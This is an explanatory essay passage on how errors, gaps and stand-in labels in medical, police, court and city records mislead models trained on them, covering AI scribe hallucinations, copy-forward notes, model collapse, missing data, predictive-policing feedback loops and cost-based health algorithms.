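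Harrington and colleagues, by contrast, found just one error resembling an invention, a sentence that appeared twice. Their speakers talked almost continuously, and CrisperWhisper was designed to invent less. Developers can also reduce invention by further training, although this may cause other errors. One Malaysian version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of the background-noise clips, but it also missed speech, writing nothing for 58% of clips in which somebody repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli then trained versions both on clips without speech and on clips in which a computer-generated voice speaks the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best one wrote words for 2.4% of the background-noise clips and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original.

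### Copying forward

Doctors who see a patient every day often begin a new note by copying the last one and changing whatever is out of date, a practice called copying forward. An entry that was true on Monday is wrong by Thursday if the patient has recovered and nobody has deleted it. A mistake in the first note can also be copied into every later one.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* measured copying in 60,127 notes from 6,313 patient encounters. In notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctor typed 16%. Attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge, copied 17% and typed 26%. The copied share of residents' notes was 42% in 2017 and later reached 56%. A typical resident's note had nearly 10,700 characters, of which the resident had typed perhaps 1,700.

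*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 54.1% of duplicate text came from the same author's earlier writing and 45.9% from a different author. A note signed by one doctor may therefore contain another's observations, and a model that treats ten matching notes as ten separate examinations will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

It is less clear how often copying produces errors. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in intensive care, cites a hospital audit in which 92.7% of residents' daily notes contained copied text and 58% of the copied notes contained errors. Some of those errors would have occurred without copying, and the audit had few uncopied notes for comparison.

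Copying also weakens the common argument that random errors average out in large datasets, because they do so only if they are independent of each other. A wrong allergy copied into ten daily notes counts ten times in training. Deleting repeated passages would solve that problem but would also remove valid repetition, such as a tenth daily entry for a wound that is still open.

### Notes that AI drafts

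An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a large language model to draft the note, which the clinician then checks and signs. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences of notes written by such a model. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Nearly all of the researchers worked only for Tortus AI, a London AI scribe company.

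Both rates are low, but they are per sentence. If inventions occurred independently in each sentence, a note of 30 sentences would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, published rates of invention range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The result from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest in that range.

Differences in counting could explain much of that range. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients were involved, as some consultations used actors and the researchers wrote others. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it considered important. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to settle disagreements, and 618 remained. On this count, 31.3% of the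 notes contained at least one error. A doctor on the team checked 21 of the remaining errors without knowing the verdicts and agreed with 20. An outside clinician checked another sample of 12 and agreed with all of them.

When Fox and colleagues replaced the reviewing model's strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A scribe's error rate therefore means little without the rule used to count errors.

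Some errors are serious. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone. Two products also recorded a treatment as given when the doctor had mentioned it and then taken it back. A model trained on such notes would learn from examinations and treatments that never happened. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) describes similar complaints from daily practice, where clinicians using scribes from the American company Abridge and other vendors have reported both misrecorded and invented conditions. These comments were voluntary, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

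To remove bad notes from an archive, developers might use a second AI model, called a judge, to compare each note with its transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted fault. In 298 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the faulty note lower, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

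The likely reason is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Doctors may not have this weakness, since they caught omissions about as often as other errors in an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. An archive that only an AI judge has cleaned would therefore contain fewer inventions (a lower f in the formula) but nearly as many omissions (about the same m).

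Human notes are not a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Not all of these are faults, since a good short note may leave things out on purpose. A scribe vendor's own comparison, which Fox and colleagues also cite, found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. The doctors' figure is high enough to raise doubts about how the vendor counted.

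When AI drafts a clinical note, the archived version is usually a mixture of AI text and the clinician's edits. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians filed. The clinicians consistently replaced everyday expressions with medical terms. This shows that they edit the wording, but it doesn't establish whether they catch errors.

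### Police reports

Software can also draft a police officer's report from body-camera audio. There is less evidence on this use, and it concerns the transcription step. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) measured a word error rate of 32.44% on body-camera audio for WhisperX, a program built on Whisper, and attributed the errors to noise, movement and people talking over each other. The reference transcript had only 484 words, so another recording could give a very different figure.

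*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that Whisper transcribed routine traffic stops well but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes. These errors would be systematic even if the software treated all speakers alike, because their rate depends on the kind of event. A violent arrest would get a worse transcript than a speeding stop, although far more may depend on that transcript.

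Neither study followed the errors into a finished report. A language model may turn a garbled transcript into smooth prose, and the officer, who was there, may or may not correct it. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with experience of policing, argues that staff under pressure check whether a polished draft reads well rather than whether it has merged two people's accounts. If they do correct it, the file usually shows no trace of the change, so the force cannot tell a reliable program from one whose mistakes careful officers keep fixing. This is an opinion from experience, but it is consistent with the pilot study in which most people left wrong place names and pronouns uncorrected.

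### When machine-written records become training data

Once AI drafts are in the archive, the next model may train on them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what would happen if this went on unchecked. They trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new reports alone, and repeated the cycle up to a fourth generation. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200, and a sample of the last generation contained no mention of a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

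In a second experiment, each generation of the model was trained on the same real chest X-rays, but with reports written by the previous generation. The rate of reports with "no acute findings" despite a dangerous condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the fourth generation, 95.2% of images supposedly showed a collapsed lung, and 95.2% counted as normal. These last two figures are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

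The decline should be slower in real archives than in this design, because older human notes remain available for training. A scribe's draft also starts from a real conversation, whereas the radiology model in the first experiment had no patient to describe. Clinicians edit drafts before filing them, but the models in the experiment never trained on corrected versions. He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated the process and that contamination may be more gradual in practice.

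They also tried mixing real reports back in at each generation, which comes closer to a real archive. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Without real reports, perplexity on real text reached 211.5 by the fourth generation, 39 times its starting value. With a quarter of the reports real it was 8.2, and with three quarters 6.2. By this measure, even a modest share of real reports prevents most of the damage. Variety was harder to preserve. With a quarter of the reports real, the model's output had still shrunk to 43 different words. Adding more machine-written reports made perplexity worse.

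AI text can also do harm when another model reads it, even without training on it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) compared the effects of inserting AI-written summaries and copied human text of the same length into patients' charts. With the AI summaries in the chart, a model wrote less accurate accounts of the hospital stay. With the most text inserted, the difference was a little under half a point on a five-point scale, about half of the variation between repeated runs on the same chart. Having AI reword the human text made no difference, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

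This loop already exists in speech recognition. Zolkepli notes that developers trained two smaller systems, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts produced by Whisper, and that Nvidia built Granary, a 25-language training collection, in the same way. Granary's makers first filtered out invented text. Zolkepli argues that this cleans the data but does not fix the fault, because the new system is never trained on noise paired with the correct output, which is no text. It is plausible that these successors inherited the fault, but Zolkepli's tests of five models did not include any of them. Selecting audio for speech also hides the fault. Whisper's obvious failures occurred in 54.70% of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube sound, but in only 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had already cut down to the speech.

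## Events and people missing from the record

Records also mislead when they lack something that the new use requires. These omissions include a blood test nobody ordered, a burglary nobody reported, a remark that an AI scribe left out of a note, and a person who never dealt with the institution. Developers commonly treat a missing diagnosis or incident as a "no", so in the training data an unrecorded event looks the same as one that never happened.

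### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a gap. For example, a porter might drop one tray of blood samples in a thousand, regardless of whose blood is in it. A developer training a model on the records then has fewer results, but they still represent the patients who gave blood.

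Data are called "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on facts that the record does contain. Suppose a clinic measures cholesterol in 90% of its patients over 50 and 10% of its younger patients, chosen at random within each group. The groups are the same size and their true averages are 5.8 and 4.8, so the clinic's true average is 5.3, but the recorded values average 5.7. Because every file states the patient's age, an analyst can average each group separately and weight the two equally to get 5.3.

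Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among cases that look alike in the record. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* checked the deaths in a database of lung cancer patients against a more reliable source. Among patients whose deaths the database had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of their death, and 74% within four months. In the database, they look like patients who stopped coming for care. An analyst who treats them as possibly still alive will overestimate survival. For patients whose first treatment was platinum chemotherapy, median survival was overestimated by about half a month. In a simulated version of the database that contained only 63.4% of deaths, the overestimate was 3.3 months.

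Nobody can tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values themselves. Analysts have to rely on what they know about how the gaps arise. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025) argues that key measurements in health records are probably missing not at random, because clinicians decide whom to measure. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale, but may not record the pallor.

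Filling such gaps is slow and can introduce bias. Lotspeich and colleagues wanted ten measures of bodily wear and tear for each of 100 patients, but 413 of the 1,000 values were missing. Four reviewers spent about 100 hours searching the patients' charts for diagnoses that implied what a missing value would have been, such as diabetes for a missing blood sugar test, and filled 45 gaps. A program that searched diagnosis codes, using a list that a language model had extended and clinicians had approved, also filled 45. Both methods looked for illnesses, so they could fill gaps only with unhealthy values and added no evidence of good health.

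### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Health records show what happened and when, but they do not explicitly document why, as Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A model can still detect traces of the reasons. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how strong these traces are in *Biases in electronic health record data*. They took the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, apart from those over 89 or of unknown age or sex, and tried to predict who would be alive three years later using 272 types of laboratory test, one type at a time.

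For 233 of the 272 types of test, merely having had the test was associated with whether patients survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these types, patients who had been tested were more likely to die. For the other 22, mostly tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol, they were more likely to survive.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same type. For 174 types of test, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of these (68%).

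The hour of a white blood cell test can predict survival better than its result. An abnormal count may be a sign of infection or leukaemia, yet 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour reflects a doctor's concern that the result does not capture. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using only one type of test in each. The study therefore does not establish that timing would still predict survival better than results in a model that included the patient's diagnoses and drugs.

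A larger model can use testing patterns even if its developers don't intend it to. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital who had multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) or ovarian cancer. The model predicts which of 162 complications will newly appear in a patient's record within two years. To limit the influence of testing patterns, the team used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeat tests from the same day, and had a second model fill in the missing values, which made up more than half of the total. The main model's input therefore didn't show which tests doctors had ordered, but it still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart they were.

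To test how well the pattern of measurement alone could predict complications, Lübberstedt and colleagues trained a model on the number of measurements and the time they spanned, without the results. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a patient who develops a complication above one who does not, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The model averaged 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. It therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing without using any laboratory results.

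Test results and testing patterns overlap, so the full model does not necessarily get two thirds of its performance from the patterns. Patients with failing kidneys, for example, have both abnormal results and frequent tests. In another check, the team shuffled which test was which, so that a sodium value might appear as a platelet count. The score fell to 0.57, although the amount of testing was unchanged. The team concluded that the model depends on the values. That is probably right, but nonsensical values could also have stopped the model from using the patterns it had learned, so the two checks give only rough bounds on the effect.

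A model can reasonably rely on testing patterns if it forecasts patient outcomes at the same institution, under the same test-ordering habits, and for a purpose that won't change those habits. For example, a hospital forecasting how many beds it will need next week can reasonably let the model use the fact that a blood test was ordered at 4 a.m.

The forecasts become unreliable when testing habits differ. Agniel and colleagues warned that a model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that developers should update such models as practice changes. Kervezee and colleagues note that hospitals typically take blood samples in the early morning. On a ward that draws everyone's blood then, a 4 a.m. test does not suggest that staff were worried about the patient. Tests can also be missing for reasons unrelated to health. Agniel and colleagues cite dozens of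 studies in which cancer patients who lived far from a treatment centre had less screening and worse outcomes, so a short file may belong to someone who could not easily get there.

The problem is worst when a hospital uses a model to decide which patients get a doctor's attention. A patient whose deterioration nobody has noticed will have few tests, so the model will predict a lower risk and a doctor will be less likely to visit. The model then repeats the staff's existing judgement when they most need a second opinion. A hospital could at least check for this risk before using the model by training a second one on test counts alone, as the Munich team did.

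### Full files belong to sicker people

Many developers deal with gaps by keeping only patients whose files contain enough data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) showed in *Hidden in plain sight* which patients this favours. They studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at three New York hospitals, and counted the days with laboratory results in the year before. To measure health independently of how full the file was, they used the grade that an anaesthetist gives each patient after an examination, from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone with a severe disease that constantly threatens life. They left out grades 5 and 6, for dying and brain-dead patients, because these were rare.

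After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients in grade 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in grade 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results for the year, so a rule that requires results would exclude them. A rule that requires several days of results would exclude healthy patients at a much higher rate than sick ones.

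Patients can have extensive records for reasons other than illness. Patients with a pregnancy or childbirth diagnosis averaged 6.3 days with results, more than those with circulatory diseases (5.2). Selecting patients by how much data they have therefore produces an unusual mix of people, and a model trained on them may misjudge the risk of someone who seldom sees a doctor. The study could not include people who had no procedure at these hospitals.

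A sparse record can also belong to someone who gets care elsewhere. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that critical events may then be missing from any one institution's data. Comet's developers required repeat visits to address this, but such a rule over-represents sick patients. Comparing included and excluded patients by age and by a measure of health from outside the record would show how much the rule changed the population.

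### Incidents nobody reported

Call logs omit events that nobody reports. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 fallen trees in a year, but residents report 60 in Northside and 30 in Southside. A model trained on the log will forecast twice as many fallen trees in Northside, and a city that assigns crews according to the forecast will send twice as many crews there, although both districts have the same need.

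No one can detect the mistake from the counts, because each count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, and different pairs of numbers can give the same product. Southside's 30 could come from 100 incidents with 30% reported, 50 with 60% reported, or 30 with all reported. Ten years of logs would give larger counts but still would not separate the number of incidents from the reporting rate.

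Repeat calls about the same tree can resolve it. Suppose people call independently of each other, and every tree lies there for the same length of time. The number of calls per tree then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate. If the average is μ calls per tree, the share of trees with at least one call is

share reported = 1 − e^(−μ)

In Northside, where 60% of trees are reported, μ is about 0.92, so 100 trees produce 92 calls about 60 different trees, or 1.5 calls per logged tree. In Southside, where 30% are reported, μ is about 0.36, so 100 trees produce 36 calls about 30 trees, or 1.2 per logged tree. An analyst who sees only the log can use these averages to calculate the share of trees reported in each district, and from that the total of 100 trees in each.

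Fallen trees stay on the ground for different lengths of time, because crews remove some within a day and others after months. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, therefore estimate reports per day instead of the share of incidents that people ever report. They count days from the first report, which establishes that the incident exists, until the city inspects or repairs the problem, or for 100 days. In the simplest version of the method, the reporting rate for a group of similar incidents is the total number of further reports divided by the total number of days. The first report is excluded because every incident in the log has one. If ten incidents were each observed for 20 days and drew ten further reports in total, the rate is 10/200, or one report every 20 days. The average wait before the first report should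 then also be about 20 days, although nobody saw when the incidents began.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to requests about street trees in New York between 2017 and 2020, accounting for the type of problem, the tree's size and condition, and the inspector's risk rating. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average wait before anyone reported it was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the waits were 111 and 221 days. Reports came faster in denser neighbourhoods and in those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Chicago's data also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the links with demographics were not the same as in New York.

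The researchers could test their predictions of reporting delays after Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. They sorted the incidents reported over the next ten days into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' actual average delays followed the predictions closely (a correlation of 0.88). For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing places or types of problem, but of little use for estimating when a particular tree fell.

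The method also assumes that reports are independent. Liu and colleagues removed repeat requests by the same caller for this reason, and warn that the method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. They suggest that it could work for emergency calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. A street fight might have such witnesses, but an assault at home usually would not, so repeat calls cannot show how much goes unreported for many of the crimes that matter most. The method also needs a log that links repeat calls to one incident. Developers often want to delete near-identical entries when cleaning data, which would remove the repeat calls the method relies on.

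### Patrols that create their own records

Police records contain both incidents that residents report and incidents that officers find themselves. A crime that no resident reports can enter the records only if an officer is there to see it, so the records depend on where the force sends its patrols. Software that uses the records to decide where to send patrols can therefore affect its own training data.

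Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police forces, on Oakland's police records. It would have sent patrols to Black residents' areas at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

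They next simulated how the patrols would affect the records. Whenever the algorithm chose a location, they added 20% to the crimes recorded there and fed the updated records back into the algorithm. Its confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen rose steadily.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day somebody draws a ball to decide which district gets the patrol, then puts it back. If the patrol finds a crime, one more ball of that colour goes in. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B. The model should estimate that the districts are nearly the same, but B's share of the balls approaches 100%, because B gains slightly more per visit and each gain brings more visits. If the two rates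 are equal, the split settles at a random value, and the number of balls of each colour at the start affects which values are likely.

The result describes the long run, and with rates as close as 10% and 11% the drift is slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, A will typically have about 10,000 by the time B has twice as many. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using the Oakland estimates for the two regions with the most recorded incidents, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The busier region should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

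Including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, weakened the loop but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also found a repair: if the software sends 90% of patrols to a district, it should discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there, so that extra patrols no longer produce extra data. In simulation, this brought the forecasts back to the true rates. The repair works only if the rates at which residents report crime match the true rates in every district, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. In a city like the one with Northside and Southside, it would remove the effect of patrols but not the effect of under-reporting.

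Defenders of the software object that the Oakland study tested it on drug crime, which it isn't sold to predict. PredPol told Mic, for its article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, add that most such systems rely on crimes like burglary, which victims report. If so, any feedback loop would send police towards places where people call for help.

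Brantingham and colleagues also draw on a trial of real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as common on algorithm days, but recorded crime there was also about twice as common, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

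The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than an analyst's choices did. But it was unlikely to detect a feedback loop, because a loop builds up over months, and the algorithm's days and the analysts' days both added crimes to the same police database, from which the algorithm and presumably the analysts drew. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that pessimism may be warranted if a police force uses the method on arrests or discretionary crimes. Two of the three researchers had also co-written the paper that introduced the algorithm.

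The Human Rights Data Analysis Group defends the Oakland study in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). It explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison, which most crimes lack. It adds that reported crime is also uneven, since some communities call the police more readily than others. The runaway loop is a serious risk where officers generate most of the records, as with drugs. For burglary, unequal reporting is probably the bigger problem, and it can mislead a model without any loop. The demonstrations of the loop come from simulations, so its speed in a working police force remains uncertain.

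### Defendants whose outcomes nobody can see

Court records have a related gap because judges release some defendants before trial and jail others. A developer may want to predict who would miss their court date if released, but jailed defendants have no chance to miss it, so only released defendants have labels. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have an outcome. It also affects lenders, who never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

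*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to train a model that predicts missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and age. The model was trained only on released defendants, because jailed defendants have no chance to miss court. But judges also see things that are not in the file, such as a defendant's manner or a family in the courtroom. If judges use these clues well, the people they jail are riskier than released people with identical files. The outcomes for jailed defendants are then not missing at random, and the model will underestimate the risk of releasing them.

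Part of the case for the model rests only on defendants whose outcomes are known. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The model identified these defendants from their files alone, while judges who saw defendants in the courtroom did not recognise many of the worst risks.

The researchers also compared strict and lenient judges. Court schedules assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so different judges face similar defendants on average. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know whether each of the lenient judges' 90 missed court. They let the model choose ten of those 90 to jail, starting with the highest predicted risk, and count missed court dates among the remaining 80. They can compare that count with the count for the strict judges'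 80 without guessing at missing outcomes. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did.

The headline estimates go further and require guesses about jailed defendants, whose outcomes Kleinberg and colleagues filled in from those of released defendants with similar files. They estimated that the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The comparison of judges supports the claim that the model is better at choosing whom else to jail. It cannot confirm the model's choices about whom to release among people whom even lenient judges jail, because nobody like them went free. This weakness affects the 41.9% estimate more, because that estimate depends on releasing many such people.

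Judges may also have aims besides getting defendants to court, such as preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains extended to other outcomes, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. But they could observe new crimes only through arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant. To get firmer evidence about the extra releases, a court would have to release some of the people the model recommends releasing, starting with those closest to the judges' own threshold, and record whether they returned to court.

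## Codes, costs and arrests used as stand-ins for what a model should predict

Even an arrest file with no errors can make a crime-prediction model inaccurate, because police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people. A model trained on arrests uses them as a stand-in label, or proxy, which is a recorded quantity used in place of what the model should predict. Spending is often used as a proxy for illness, and a billing code is often used as a proxy for a disease.

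A stand-in can cause problems even when the record behind it contains no errors. If an insurer paid $4,000 for a patient's care and the file shows $4,000, an auditor who compares the file with the invoices will find nothing to correct. The problem arises when a developer treats the $4,000 as a measure of how ill the patient was.

### From an illness to a label

Two steps connect an illness with a label. First, the illness leads to an entry in one of the institution's categories, such as a bill. Then a developer turns the entries into a label, for example by adding up a year's bills. At either step, the input or the output can change without the other changing.

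Medical bills can change without a change in illness. Of two equally ill patients, one who cannot take time off work sees a doctor less often and has smaller bills than one who can. A hospital that raises its prices produces larger bills for the same illnesses. An untreated disease can also get worse without producing a bill. The label also depends on which bills the developer counts and over what period. A patient who dies in February may have a smaller yearly total than one with the same disease who lives until December.

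Benefit offices also rely on imperfect signs of poverty. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a Human Rights Watch report on a cash programme in Jordan, where software scores each family's poverty from facts such as income and household expenses. Families often need a car to get to work or carry water, but owning one lowers their chance of aid, and owning one less than five years old disqualifies them. The car is an input to the score, not a training label, but it is a poor sign of wealth in the same way that a bill can be a poor sign of illness.

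A stand-in does little harm if its ratio to the quantity it replaces is the same for everyone. But suppose treating one chronic illness costs $2,000 a year in one group of patients and $1,500 in another, because the second group gets less care. An accurate forecast of $6,000 then corresponds to three illnesses in the first group and four in the second, yet software that ranks patients by forecast spending will rank these patients equally.

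### Choosing patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents this pattern in commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile and prompted family doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

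The software calculates its score from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their outcomes that year.

The score was fair to both groups as a forecast of spending. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and the percentage gap was similarly small among the top 5%. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

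Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, distance, distrust of doctors and discrimination as likely causes, but their data could not separate the effects of each. Whatever the cause, a model that accurately predicted spending had to predict less for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

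To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of the group above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No software could achieve this in practice, because the simulation used the number of illnesses patients turned out to have, which software could not know in advance.

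In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and kinds of input, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk, in the third of the data that the researchers held back from training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
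|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, and all three predicted the other labels reasonably well. A developer who compared only accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use, even though the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

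Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's enrolment rate, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

There were reasons to choose cost. The programme existed partly to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind on their cost forecasts. Obermeyer and colleagues argued that such programmes save money mainly by preventing crises, so avoidable costs are a better target even when the aim is to save money. None of the labels measures how much each patient would gain from joining, which is what a health system most wants to know. Health systems instead assume that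 the sickest patients gain most.

The count of illnesses is also a stand-in, because it comes from recorded diagnoses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count will miss some of their illnesses, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

After the researchers contacted the software's maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. After adjustment for score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The maker and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That figure describes scores in a test, so it does not show how many more Black patients got a nurse. The researchers then worked with the maker, unpaid, to try to put better labels into a future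 version.

### Diagnosis codes and sepsis

Payment affects diagnosis codes too, even though they seem closer to illness than costs do. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals treat sepsis with fluids, either cheap salt solutions called crystalloids or crystalloids plus albumin, a more expensive protein. Patients who receive albumin are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, while among those given only crystalloids, only the most severe cases get one.

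Suppose albumin makes no difference to survival. A hospital gives it to 100 sepsis patients and gives another 100 crystalloids only. In each group, 10 of the 20 severely ill patients die and 8 of the 80 less ill patients die, so the death rate is 18%. If the hospital gives a sepsis code to every albumin patient but only to the 20 severe cases in the other group, the death rates among coded patients are 18% with albumin and 50% without, and albumin appears to save lives. Doutreligne and colleagues did not measure the size of this bias in real records, but they note that pooled results from randomised trials found no average effect of albumin on deaths. They identified sepsis from clinical criteria in their own analysis.

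A model that learned to predict the code would likewise treat albumin as a sign of sepsis and underestimate the risk of less severely ill patients on cheap fluids.

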